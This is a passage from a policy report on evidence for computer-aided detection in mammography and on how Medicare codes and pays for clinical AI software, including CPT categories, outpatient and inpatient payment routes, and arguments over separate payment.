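This comparison is valuable because it uses the same radiologists' readings with and without CAD, so differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain the gap. But half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93 percent of their mammograms, and the group's readings without CAD probably included little more than 200 cancers. The result was barely statistically significant, and the researchers advised caution about it. *Computer-Aided Detection May Not Improve Breast Cancer Screening* quotes one of them, Diana Buist,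 saying that the evidence showed "no added benefit and potentially more harm".

### In situ cancers and overdiagnosis

In situ cancers are still confined to a milk duct. They often appear on a mammogram as tiny calcium deposits, which CAD is good at marking. In all three studies described so far, radiologists found more in situ cancers with CAD, but their detection of invasive cancers did not increase. The increase in the in situ rate was statistically significant only in the 2015 study.

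Fenton's group found the same pattern in Medicare records. *Short-term outcomes of screening mammography using computer-aided detection* (2013) covers 409,459 mammograms of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89, from 2001 to 2006. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an in situ diagnosis within a year were 17 percent higher with CAD, while the odds of an invasive cancer diagnosis were the same. Among women without cancer, the odds of a further, diagnostic mammogram were 28 percent higher with CAD, and the odds of a biopsy were 10 percent higher.

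Whether the extra in situ diagnoses helped anyone depends on whether those cancers would have caused harm if left undetected. Some in situ cancers become invasive, and treating them early may save a life. Others never cause symptoms, or grow so slowly that the woman dies of something else first. Diagnosing a disease that would never have harmed the patient is called overdiagnosis. An overdiagnosed woman cannot benefit from treatment, but she still goes through the fear, the surgery, and often radiation. Her doctor cannot tell that she is overdiagnosed, and after successful treatment she may well believe that screening saved her.

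Overdiagnosis is a greater risk for Medicare's patients because older women are more likely to die of other causes. Fenton told The ASCO Post that in situ disease "progresses slowly, if at all". The ASCO Post also reports his later estimate that CAD accounted for 11.9 percent of Medicare patients' in situ diagnoses in 2009. From 2001 to 2009, CAD led to treatment for an estimated 4,612 more women. Nobody knows how many of them were overdiagnosed. Finding out would require following similar groups of women for many years to see whether those screened with CAD later had fewer invasive cancers or deaths, which none of these studies did.

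The Medicare study also contains the best American evidence for CAD. Among women with invasive cancer, the odds that it was at stage I or II, rather than the more advanced stages III and IV, were 27 percent higher with CAD. If 90 of every 100 invasive cancers were at stage I or II without CAD, about 92 would be with it. That shift, if real, would matter to the women concerned, and it could occur without an increase in the total number of invasive cancers diagnosed if radiologists found at screening some tumours that would otherwise have caused symptoms a few months later. However, the 2011 study, which included younger women, found no improvement in stage. The Medicare researchers also warned that their follow-up was short and that the women screened with CAD may have differed in ways they had not measured.

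### One reader with CAD against two readers

CAD's strongest result comes from an English trial called CADET II. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each screening mammogram independently, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012). Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen and her colleagues tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008).

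The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three centres to one of three groups. Two small groups had either double reading or single reading with CAD. The other 28,723 women had both, which allowed a comparison of the two methods on the same films. In this group, the methods together found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199, and one reader with CAD found 198. Both methods must have found about 170 of the same cancers, with 29 found only by double reading and 28 only with CAD. The recall rate was 3.4 percent for double reading and 3.9 percent with CAD, or about 140 more women recalled in a group of this size.

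The comparison is fairer than those in the American studies because each woman served as her own control. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) explains that the reported sensitivity of about 87 percent for each method is too high because the researchers did not yet have complete data on interval cancers. The missing data affect both methods equally, so the two remain equal in sensitivity.

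American facilities usually added CAD to a single radiologist's reading rather than replacing a second radiologist with it. CADET II had no group in which one person read the films without CAD, so it could not directly measure what CAD adds to a single reader.

Gilbert's British study offers an indirect argument that CAD would help a single reader. Double reading finds 4 to 14 percent more cancers than single reading, so if one reader with CAD matches two readers, CAD should raise a single reader's detection by a similar amount. Gilbert's group suggested that CAD could improve detection in countries with single reading. But this argument holds only if American radiologists would respond to CAD as the British readers did, and they work differently. American radiologists in the 2015 study recalled about 9 percent of women, more than twice the British rate. About one in twenty of the women they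 recalled had cancer, compared with almost one in five of those recalled in the British group read with CAD. Radiologists who already recall more of the doubtful cases may gain less from CAD.

One American practice made the British comparison between double reading and single reading with CAD. Matthew Gromet's group at Charlotte Radiology had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, then switched to one radiologist with CAD. After reviewing 231,221 mammograms, Gromet told AuntMinnie, in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, that sensitivity had stayed high and the recall rate was lower than with double reading. This supports using CAD in place of a second reader, but few American facilities had a second reader to replace.

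### Why the early results did not carry over

The test sets contained a far higher proportion of cancers than screening does. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, of which 31 were mammograms taken before an interval cancer. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings instead of 32.2 percent, and they recalled 23.9 percent of the cancer-free cases instead of 16.9 percent. In that set, they made about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. But only about five in 1,000 screened women have cancer. Among 1,000 screened women, the same percentage-point changes would give half an extra cancer and about 70 extra false recalls, or roughly 140 extra false recalls per extra cancer. This is close to the 157 recalls per cancer that Fenton's group estimated in 2007 from actual practice.

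The rarity of cancer also affects how radiologists treat the marks. Robert Nishikawa, who studied CAD at the University of Chicago, told Yeager in *In CAD We Trust?* that for every 1,000 women, CAD may point to one cancer that the radiologist would have missed, but it also makes about 2,000 false marks. Radiologists learn from experience that marks almost never mean cancer, and many stop paying serious attention to them. In Freer and Ulissey's study, they dismissed 97.4 percent of the marks. In a large reader study published in 2014, which used digital mammograms from a national screening trial, the marks had no effect on radiologists' interpretations.

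Other radiologists may trust the software too much when it marks nothing. Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes Stephen Taplin and colleagues' reader study of visible masses. For cancers the software marked, the radiologists' detection rate was 83.1 percent with CAD and 82.7 percent without it. For cancers it left unmarked, the rate fell from 37.4 percent without CAD to 30.1 percent with it. The radiologists were supposed to ignore the absence of a mark, but they appear to have taken it as reassurance. This could explain the lower sensitivity of the 107 radiologists in the 2015 study. Freer and Ulissey could not have observed the effect because their radiologists had to record an opinion before seeing the marks.

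The early studies also measured success by the number of cancers found, which counts an overdiagnosed in situ cancer as much as an invasive cancer caught in time. Sensitivity has the same flaw, because finding a harmless cancer counts as a success, while missing one never counts as a failure because it never causes symptoms. CAD's tendency to find more in situ disease should therefore have made its sensitivity look better than it was, yet the 2015 study found no improvement.

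### What CAD's defenders objected to

Fenton's 2007 study provoked an outcry from CAD's advocates. They pointed out that only seven of its 43 facilities used CAD, only 7 percent of the mammograms were read with it, and different radiologists did the readings with and without it. Yee, in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, also reports the reaction to the 2011 study. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, objected that the data were from 1998 to 2006 and that the software had improved greatly since then. Others noted that the software was designed for film. Defenders could also argue that radiologists need time to learn to use CAD and were still learning during the early studies.

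The 2015 study addresses most of these objections. All its mammograms were digital, and radiologists read 79 percent of them with CAD. Comparing the same 107 radiologists' readings with and without CAD addresses the objection that different people did the readings. To allow for learning, the researchers left out each radiologist's first year with CAD, and the results did not change. They also found no overall benefit among younger women, older women, or women with dense breasts, in whom cancers are harder to see. The study cannot fully answer Linver's point, because its data end in 2009 and manufacturers kept updating their software.

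The most serious objection is still that nobody assigned the women to CAD at random. Radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms, which would make it look worse than it was. The two groups also differed in recorded characteristics. About 83 percent of the mammograms with CAD were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49 percent of those without, and breast density was missing for 14 percent of the mammograms with CAD and 40 percent of those without. The researchers adjusted for many such differences, but they could not adjust for those they had not recorded. A randomised American trial could have settled the matter, but it would have had to be very large. Fenton's group calculated in 2007 that a reliable test of sensitivity would take about 750,000 mammograms.

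Reviews have also disagreed. A 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies found that CAD increased recalls without significantly improving detection, while *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a later review that found higher sensitivity and higher recall rates.

Some defenders of CAD blamed the radiologists who used it. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, told Yee that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images, which is the wrong order. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh feared that radiologists had grown complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcium deposits. Nishikawa still believed that reading with CAD was better than reading without it, and suggested that facilities review their missed cancers to learn how often their radiologists had ignored a correct mark. Better training might have made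 CAD more useful, but Medicare's fee did not depend on how well radiologists used the marks.

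## Medicare's current codes and payment routes for clinical AI

Medicare stopped paying a separate fee for CAD on mammograms in 2017. In 2018 it began paying for FFRCT, and it now pays separately for a growing list of software that takes measurements from scans, heart tracings or photographs of the eye. In July 2026 CMS listed 36 billing codes for such software in its proposed rule for hospital outpatient departments.

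Medicare has no single payment rate for clinical AI and no single test for whether a product qualifies for payment. A hospital's payment depends on whether the patient is an inpatient or an outpatient. It also depends on whether the software produces a new measurement or helps with a task that the doctor's fee already covers.

### How software gets a CPT code

The AMA's editorial panel grants a Category I code to a service that meets five conditions. The FDA must have cleared or approved any device the service needs. Many doctors across the country must perform it, and they must perform it about as often as its intended use suggests. It must be consistent with current medical practice, and published literature must document its clinical efficacy.

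A Category III code is much easier to obtain. Doctors must already be performing the service on patients, and the applicant then needs only one further kind of support. This can be backing from an adviser in a relevant medical specialty, peer-reviewed literature that supports the service's "actual or potential" efficacy, or a study protocol that an ethics board has approved. Software can therefore have a Category III code before anyone has trial results. The code expires after five years unless the panel renews it or replaces it with a Category I code.

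Two of the Category I conditions concern how widely doctors use a service, which is a poor guide to whether it helps patients. CAD would have met both easily, since radiologists were using it for about 80 percent of Medicare screening mammograms by 2009. The condition on published literature is harder to meet, but an accuracy study can count as evidence of efficacy for a diagnostic service.

CPT codes of this kind also describe a service rather than a brand. If the panel creates a code because of one company's studies, a competitor whose software does the same job can bill under it as soon as the FDA permits its sale. A competitor that obtained 510(k) clearance by showing equivalence to the first company's product receives the same fee without having run a comparable study.

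The panel's three classes of AI describe how the software and the doctor divide the work:

- **Assistive** software detects something clinically relevant and points it out. It draws no conclusion, and a doctor interprets the data. CAD fits this description.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or quantifies the data and produces a clinically meaningful result, which a doctor then interprets. The code for FFRCT uses this word.
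- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

The panel divides autonomous software into three levels. At level I, the software proposes a diagnosis or treatment, but only a doctor can act on it. At level II, it starts the next step but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At level III, it goes ahead unless a doctor intervenes.

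The class does not determine the price. Medicare pays about $1,000 for FFRCT, which a doctor must still interpret, and far less for an eye examination that the software completes by itself.

### The leading codes

The table lists codes in force in 2026 for six common uses. Dollar amounts are national rates before local adjustment.

| What the software does | Code | Category | How Medicare pays |
|---|---|---|---|
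| Detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a doctor's reading | 92229 | I | National price under the physician fee schedule |
| Calculates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a heart CT (FFRCT) | 75580 | I | $997 in outpatient departments, $903 under the physician fee schedule (2024) |
| Measures plaque in the coronary arteries from a heart CT | 75577 | I | $950.50 in outpatient departments (2026) |
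| Estimates the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram (ECG) | 0764T, 0765T | III | Local contractors set the price under the physician fee schedule |
| Measures brain volume and lesions on MRI and compares them with an earlier scan | 0865T, 0866T | III | Local contractors set the price under the physician fee schedule |
| Estimates fracture risk from the texture of bone on a bone-density scan | 77089 | I | National price under the physician fee schedule |

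The ECG and brain MRI services each have two codes because the software can analyse both new and existing recordings or scans. A hospital can sell an additional analysis of an existing scan without bringing the patient back.

Plaque analysis followed the same path as FFRCT. Hospitals billed it under Category III codes for several years, and it received its Category I code in January 2026. CMS puts services without reliable cost data into price bands, called new technology APCs, and pays the midpoint of the band for each service. Plaque analysis is in the $901 to $1,000 band, so its rate is $950.50. The patient normally owes 20 percent of an outpatient payment, or about $190 for a plaque analysis, unless supplementary insurance covers it.

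### How often hospitals and doctors bill for AI

A few products account for most of the insurance billing for clinical AI. In a 2023 *NEJM AI* paper, Kevin Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for 16 AI procedures with billing codes. They found 67,306 claims for FFRCT and 15,097 for autonomous diabetic eye examinations. Most of the others had no more than a few hundred each. AI use was more common in richer, metropolitan areas with academic hospitals.

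These figures understate how much AI hospitals use, because software without a code leaves no trace in claims.

The newest figures, for plaque analysis, show much faster growth. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports claims data from MedScout, a firm that presents its findings to device companies as a guide to where to invest. Through much of 2025, doctors used plaque analysis with about 1 percent of CT scans of the coronary arteries. The share rose to 1.90 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 7.09 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The number of sites billing for it rose from 345 in 2025 to 865 in 2026.

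MedScout concludes that reimbursement determines which imaging AI tools become widely used. The timing fits that conclusion, as it did for CAD after April 2001. But private insurers began covering plaque analysis in October 2025, three months before the Category I code took effect, so either change could explain the growth in the national totals. Comparing Medicare patients with privately insured ones would help distinguish the two effects, because the private insurers' decision changed coverage only for their own members. If use grew just as fast among Medicare patients, the new code would be the more likely cause. Sales campaigns timed to the new code could also have contributed.

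Plaque analysis is still far less common than CAD was at a similar stage. Two years after Medicare began paying for CAD, radiologists used it for about a quarter of Medicare screening mammograms. But a plaque analysis costs Medicare about 50 times as much as a CAD reading did in 2003, so it can become expensive at a much lower rate of use.

### Outpatient departments and Software as a Medical Service

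CMS used to call clinical algorithms "Software as a Service", a computer industry term for programs that customers rent online. In its 2026 outpatient rule, it asked for comments on how to pay for them (HFMA, *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary*, 2025). In its proposal for 2027, issued on 2 July 2026, it renamed them Software as a Medical Service (SaMS). The law firm Reed Smith describes SaMS as software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis.

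The proposal had four main parts:

1. CMS would designate 36 codes as SaMS.
2. It would move 21 of them, which already earned a separate fee, out of the ordinary payment groups and into new technology APCs with rates close to those of 2026.
3. It would create a status indicator, O1, for software that earns a separate outpatient payment. A status indicator is a label that tells Medicare's claims system how to pay for a code.
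4. It would move 10 codes for laboratory tests that consist only of an algorithm off the laboratory fee schedule, according to MedDeviceGuide, a trade publication.

CMS has adopted at least the main idea of its July proposal. *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the agency finalised the outpatient rule on 3 November 2026. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that Medicare recognised software as a medical service in a payment rule that month, and that officials are still working out how to value some AI services. Bettelheim does not list the codes or rates in the final rule, so the details here come from the July proposal.

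The move to new technology APCs would change how CMS prices the software. In an ordinary payment group, software shares a price with other services of similar cost, such as diagnostic tests, and that price changes as their costs do. In a new technology APC, CMS can choose a band for each code separately, but the bands are fairly coarse. A service previously priced at $997 would fall in the $901 to $1,000 band, where Medicare pays $950.50, a cut of $46.50, unless CMS chose the next band up, where it pays $1,050.50.

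Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls the arrangement a "structured holding pen", because CMS has decided that its usual groups fit software badly but has no permanent replacement. Keeping rates near their 2026 level also preserves any flaws in them. If CMS set a price from a manufacturer's figures, it keeps that price under the interim policy without checking whether the software costs that much or helps patients.

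New technology rates can change sharply once CMS has claims data. For example, CMS used updated cost data to revise its 2026 rates for cardiac PET/CT scans, according to ACC. The rate for one code rose from $1,950.50 to $2,250.50, and the rate for another fell from $1,850.50 to $1,550.50. Software rates can be revised in the same way, but with a delay. CMS used claims from 2024 to set rates for 2026, according to ACR, the American College of Radiology. With the same two-year lag, claims for the plaque code introduced in January 2026 would first affect rates in 2028.

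Those claims may also misstate the software's cost, because CMS's cost-to-charge ratios are calculated for broad departments, not individual products. If a hospital pays a vendor $900 for an analysis and charges $2,000 for it, a ratio of 0.25 would put the cost at $500, which is $400 less than the hospital paid. For a hospital with an unlimited subscription, the estimate could be too high, because one more analysis costs it almost nothing.

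The estimate is less reliable when there are few claims. When a new technology service has fewer than 100 claims in a year, CMS can combine up to four years of data and use the highest of three averages. This protects a rarely used product from a sudden payment cut based on a handful of bills, but it also lets a product keep its price for years when almost nobody uses it. Most of the products in MedPAC's 2022 count fell below that threshold.

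Some codes would remain conditionally packaged under the proposal, meaning that Medicare pays for them separately only when the hospital bills them without a main service on the same claim. A hospital may therefore receive a fee for running the software on a scan from last month, but if it runs the software on the day of the scan, the payment for the scan covers the analysis. The rule is meant to prevent Medicare from paying twice for one visit, but it gives hospitals a small reason to run the analysis later.

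The laboratory codes cover tests in which software analyses data or images from a sample that a laboratory has already processed. Medicare sets most prices on the laboratory schedule according to what private insurers pay, and patients usually owe nothing for the tests. Patients normally owe 20 percent for outpatient services, so moving the tests to outpatient payment could leave some patients with a bill. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the proposed physician fee rule for 2027 included matching changes to the laboratory schedule.

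### Doctors' offices and the physician fee schedule

When a doctor's office runs the software, Medicare pays under the physician fee schedule, where CMS treats the licence fee as an indirect cost. CMS can still set a national price by using the value of a service it considers similar in cost, a method called a crosswalk. The resulting fee is predictable, but it is a poor indicator of what a practice pays the vendor.

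Contractors generally set the price for Category III codes and may pay nothing. A company selling ECG software therefore has to persuade several contractors, and two cardiologists using the same program in different states may receive different amounts.

Fees for software on this schedule will also fall slightly in 2027, when the standard conversion factor drops from $33.40 to $32.63. Kent explains that this is mainly because a one-year increase of 2.5 percent expires. The payment for a software service worth 20 relative value units would fall from $668.00 to $652.60, but the vendor's licence fee does not fall with it.

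By law, CMS must offset changes in relative values that would alter total physician spending by more than $20 million a year. It usually does this by adjusting the conversion factor. If doctors begin billing for a costly new algorithm, part of the money may therefore come from slightly lower fees for other services. Outpatient payment has a similar rule, so Medicare can raise rates for software by lowering rates for other care, without increasing its overall budget.

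AI can also affect doctors' income when Medicare pays no separate fee for it. Bettelheim points out that Medicare may keep paying rates based on a doctor's labour after AI has reduced it. If software cuts the time for reading a scan from ten minutes to eight, the radiologist can read a quarter more scans in the same time, each at the old fee. Medicare would share in the saving only after CMS noticed the change and lowered the service's relative value.

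### Inpatients and the new technology add-on

For inpatients, software can earn extra money only through the new technology add-on payment (NTAP). Under the standard pathway, a manufacturer has to pass three tests:

- **Newness.** The technology must have come onto the market recently, generally within the past two to three years, and must not be substantially similar to an older one.
- **Cost.** Patients treated with it must be expensive enough that the fixed payment would be inadequate.
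- **Substantial clinical improvement.** It must improve substantially on the treatments or diagnostic methods already available.

The third test is the strictest evidence requirement in Medicare's pricing rules, but it does not always require proof that patients fare better. A diagnostic technology can pass if it detects a condition earlier than existing methods and evidence shows that the diagnosis changes how doctors manage the patient. That change in treatment is the fourth rung of the evidence ladder. A trial showing fewer deaths or less disability would also satisfy the test.

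Viz.ai's ContaCT set the precedent for Medicare add-on payments for AI. The software checks brain scans for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. From October 2020, Medicare paid up to $1,040 extra for a stay in which the hospital used it. ContaCT qualified under the standard pathway, on the argument that alerting specialists sooner reduced the time to treatment.

CMS also created the alternative pathway for devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation, which have to pass only the cost test. The FDA grants this designation to devices that could diagnose or treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively. A manufacturer can obtain it during development, when there may be only a reasonable expectation of benefit. The law behind the CAD fee also relied on expected benefit.

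The fiscal 2027 inpatient rule eliminates this pathway. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, CMS was concerned about how little evaluation the applications received. CMS also repealed the equivalent pathway to temporary outpatient payments for new devices.

The alternative pathway probably closes on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028, although the rule's regulations took effect a year earlier, on 1 October 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The later date comes from the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *FY 2027 Medicare IPPS FR Rule Summary*, which lists a change in new technology payments starting that day.

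The same rule approved an add-on payment, from 1 October 2026, for software made by the Israeli company Aidoc. The software examines CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for a broad set of urgent findings and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) calls it CARE Multi-Triage CT Body, while the payment documents use the name BriefCase-Triage.

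CMS pays the add-on in the same way whether it has found a substantial clinical improvement or accepted a Breakthrough designation instead. The add-on payment for Aidoc's tool therefore does not by itself show which pathway the company used or whether CMS judged that the software benefits patients.

The maximum add-on is $137.53 a stay. That is 65 percent of the technology's average cost, so CMS must have put that cost at about $212. Many hospitals will receive less, because the add-on is the smaller of 65 percent of the technology's cost and 65 percent of the amount by which the stay's cost exceeds Medicare's fixed payment. If the stay costs $100 more than the fixed payment, the add-on is $65. If it costs less than the fixed payment, the hospital receives no add-on, regardless of what it paid Aidoc.

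With a subscription, a busy hospital might pay $60 a case and still qualify for up to $137.53, while a small one might pay $500 a case and lose money even at the maximum payment. ContaCT's limit was more than seven times Aidoc's, but the difference reflects CMS's estimates of cost, not of the value of stroke alerts.

At these rates, Medicare would spend a modest amount. Even if hospitals collected the maximum for 100,000 stays, Aidoc's add-on would cost about $13.8 million. Holland & Knight reports that CMS expects additional payments for all new technologies to make up roughly $0.8 billion of the $2.9 billion increase in inpatient payments for fiscal 2027. Software is likely to be a small part of that $0.8 billion, since drugs and devices can cost thousands of dollars per patient.

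### What each route requires

The routes differ most in what a manufacturer must prove. The table omits the FDA's requirements and the general rule that care must be "reasonable and necessary", which apply in every case.

| Route | What it requires | Evidence that patients do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Category III code | Use in patients, plus an adviser's support, literature on potential efficacy, or a study under way | No |
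| Category I code | Wide use and published literature on clinical efficacy | Not necessarily; studies of accuracy can count |
| Separate outpatient payment | A code, a benefit category and a price | No |
| Physician fee schedule | A code and an estimate of resources, or a contractor's price | No |
| NTAP, standard pathway | Newness, high cost and substantial clinical improvement | Sometimes; earlier diagnosis that changes treatment can be enough |
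| NTAP, alternative pathway (ending) | High cost and an FDA Breakthrough designation | No |

A contractor or CMS can demand stronger evidence when it writes a coverage determination, and private insurers can set their own terms. But a product may never go through that review. Medicare paid for the bile-duct software, for example, without any determination. The strictest route also tends to pay the least. Aidoc's add-on payment is at most $137.53, lasts two or three years and depends on the cost of the stay, whereas a hospital can receive $950.50 for every covered outpatient plaque analysis.

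### Common uses that earn no separate fee

Medicare pays nothing extra for much of the AI that radiologists use, such as software that looks for lung nodules on CT. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola says that CMS is reluctant to pay for such software partly because a fee might duplicate existing codes. The radiologist's fee for reading a chest CT already covers finding nodules.

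Software that measures something is easier to present as a separate service. Radiologists do not normally calculate the volume of plaque in every coronary artery by hand, so the software's measurement adds to what the scan's fee already covers. Nicola says in Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026) that quantitative algorithms are making progress with payment through the outpatient system. For lung nodules, hospitals can bill Category III codes for software that analyses a nodule's tissue after someone has found it.

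The distinction is a sensible way to avoid paying twice, but it has little to do with whether patients benefit. A detection program that finds treatable cancers could help patients more than a precise measurement that doesn't affect their care, yet Medicare would pay a fee only for the measurement. Companies therefore have a reason to design products that produce a new number.

Newer AI for mammograms, like older computer-aided detection, is hard to bill separately because the mammography codes already include computer-aided detection. Hospitals can receive an add-on payment for triage software only when the patient is admitted, so they get nothing extra for using Aidoc's tool on someone they scan in the emergency department and send home.

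Hospitals buy some of these products anyway. Imaging Technology News reports MedScout's finding that a shortage of radiologists is pushing hospitals to buy AI to increase capacity. A program that helps a radiologist read more scans in a day can pay for itself through the ordinary fees for those scans, even if Medicare never pays for the program.

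## The case for paying separately for clinical AI

Medicare pays American hospitals nothing extra for much of the clinical AI they use. Device makers, hospital groups and some members of Congress want it to pay separately for more of this AI, at rates that stay stable for years.

Many of them made their case in early 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes CMS, had asked the public in December 2025 how it could speed up the use of AI in clinical care. It asked about regulation, payment and research, and received nearly 500 responses by 23 February, according to the National Law Review. The argument for a separate fee has five premises:

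1. Useful clinical AI costs hospitals money to buy and run.
2. Medicare bases its rates on labour, supplies and equipment, and they leave much of that cost out.
3. Without a fee, hospitals buy software that raises revenue or cuts paperwork instead of software that helps patients.
4. Poorer and rural hospitals go without clinical AI.
5. Evidence from practice cannot accumulate for a tool that nobody can afford to use.

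Supporters argue that Medicare should pay separately for clinical AI once the FDA has authorised it. AdvaMed wrote in its response, "Medtech works. But it only works if patients have access to it." It added that Medicare has 67 million enrollees and sets a precedent for Medicaid and private insurers.

### Whose income depends on the answer

AdvaMed's members make the devices, so their sales depend on what Medicare pays. The AI Healthcare Coalition, another supporter, is also an industry group. The American Hospital Association (AHA) represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, which would collect the fee and pay the vendor out of it.

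Hospitals have mixed interests because Medicare has to offset higher outpatient payments for software with lower rates for other care. In its comments on the 2027 outpatient proposal, AHA (2026) supported separate payment as an interim policy but said that it "should not come at the expense of other services". *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the association set the same condition in its February response. Medicare could meet that condition only if Congress provided new money.

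The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, neither sells software nor bills Medicare for using it. Its response to HHS, which summarises its brief *Paying for AI in U.S. Health Care*, supports several premises of the case for separate payment but doesn't endorse the conclusion (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2026). It thinks paying for the value of care may suit AI better than paying for each use, and warns that new technology often raises health spending because insurers reward added services.

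### The cost that Medicare leaves out

Hospitals pay for more than the licence. The AHA lists data storage, staff training, maintenance, connecting the software to other systems, cybersecurity (including vendor checks and rising insurance premiums), and the time clinicians spend checking the software's output. It gives no dollar amounts. Counting clinicians' time as an added cost is open to dispute, since Medicare already pays a doctor to interpret the scan.

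Medicare pays doctors' practices for indirect costs, so AdvaMed goes too far in saying that it typically treats software costs as "indirect and therefore not reimbursable". But Medicare sets these payments by a general formula, so a practice that buys an algorithm gets about the same amount as one that does not. The second premise is therefore largely right for the individual buyer whenever the software has no fee of its own.

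Medicare also makes temporary "pass-through" payments for new outpatient devices, but software can't qualify because the device has to touch human tissue and a doctor has to implant it, insert it or apply it to a wound. AdvaMed wants CMS to drop these conditions for software.

AdvaMed also suggests counting software costs in the yearly updates to Medicare's general rates. Medicare would then pay all hospitals a little more, whether or not they used AI. This would help cover the cost without giving hospitals a reason to choose a particular product, so the second premise alone does not show that a separate fee is needed.

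### Whether hospitals buy administrative software instead

According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, many developers and health systems prioritise administrative AI, such as software that optimises billing, because it brings a clearer and faster financial return. The Center says this may divert investment from clinical tools that could improve health and save money later. Bettelheim repeats the claim but cites the Center's brief, so this is not independent support. The Center says its comments draw on its research and on interviews, but its response includes no figures for what hospitals spend on each kind of software.

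Ambient scribes, programs that listen to a patient's visit and draft the doctor's notes, are the best-documented case of software raising revenue. HIT Consultant (2026) summarises findings from *Administrative AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute. In one survey, every large health system had adopted scribes. At one system, visits billed at the highest level rose by 5 percent after it introduced them, which brought in more than $1,000 extra per provider per month. For 100 providers, that would be at least $1.2 million a year, before the cost of the scribes. Health systems can earn this money without a separate fee for the software, because more detailed notes support a higher charge for the visit.

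This shows that hospitals readily adopt software that pays for itself, but not that scribes took the place of clinical AI. A hospital could buy both unless it lacked the money or the staff to install them. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes health IT budgets as "anemic", which makes a trade-off plausible, but its main argument is that current ways of paying for AI are likely to raise the total cost of care. Hospitals may also buy scribes for reasons other than revenue, since the Bipartisan Policy Center cites early findings that they reduce burnout and improve patients' experience.

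The Center also exempts medical imaging from its claim that clinical AI lags behind administrative AI. This exception is large, since AuntMinnie's *Senators introduce medical AI reimbursement bill* reports that more than three-quarters of FDA-cleared clinical AI is for radiology. The third premise is therefore weakest in radiology, the field with the most products.

Researchers could test the premise directly by tracking hospitals' software budgets when a clinical tool gains a fee, as plaque analysis did. If the premise is right, some money should move from administrative software to the clinical tool. If hospitals only spend more in total, the lack of a fee was not what led them to buy the administrative software.

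### Poorer and rural hospitals

AHA (2025) wrote to the White House science office that inadequate reimbursement had left many hospitals without the resources to invest in AI. It cited an estimate that nearly 40 percent of hospitals operate at a loss. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA, 2026) told HHS that AI policy should avoid widening geographic disparities.

The Bipartisan Policy Center suggests that fragmented payment may be part of the reason clinical AI is used more in wealthier, metropolitan areas. But this gap appears in insurance claims for services that have billing codes, and Medicare was already paying for the most common of those services. A fee therefore does not close the gap by itself.

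A fee for each use also favours hospitals with many patients. If software costs $100,000 a year and earns $50 a scan, a hospital that does 4,000 scans a year makes a profit, but a rural hospital that does 800 collects $40,000 and loses $60,000. If the vendor charged per scan instead of per year, the rural hospital would avoid most of that loss.

Some obstacles are unrelated to Medicare's rates. The AHA notes that more than 22 percent of rural Americans lacked adequate broadband in 2020, compared with 1.5 percent of urban Americans. It suggests grants to help patients learn to use digital health tools. Grants could also cover equipment and installation, which a hospital has to pay for before it can earn any fees.

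### The circle of payment and evidence

AdvaMed says new products can get stuck with a Category III code. Insurers often treat a service with this code as experimental and pay nothing or far less than it costs, so few hospitals use it. But the AMA's panel requires wide use before it grants a Category I code, which would make payment more likely.

This circle may make it hard for a company to show that its product is popular, but the company can still test whether the product works by supplying it free to the hospitals in a trial. The trial would cost money, though, and a small company may need income from sales to pay for it.

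Supporters say several years of stable payment would produce the missing data, but the data they describe are mostly about cost. According to an announcement in Capitol Releases, the Health Tech Investment Act would guarantee five years of payment to collect adequate data on "delivery and service costs". Such data would help CMS set a price but would not show whether patients had fewer strokes or lived longer.

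The spread of CAD made very large studies possible, but only because researchers also had registries linking mammograms to later cancers. A bill for a plaque analysis shows that a hospital ran the software, but someone would still have to link that bill to the patient's outcome.

### The Health Tech Investment Act

AdvaMed and the AI Healthcare Coalition want more certainty than yearly CMS rules can give. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Health Tech Investment Act* (2025), would write much of what AdvaMed wants into law. Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Marsha Blackburn introduced it in April 2025. AdvaMed endorsed it at once in *Bipartisan Health Tech Investment Act Will Enhance Patient Access*. Its main terms concern software that hospitals use for outpatients:

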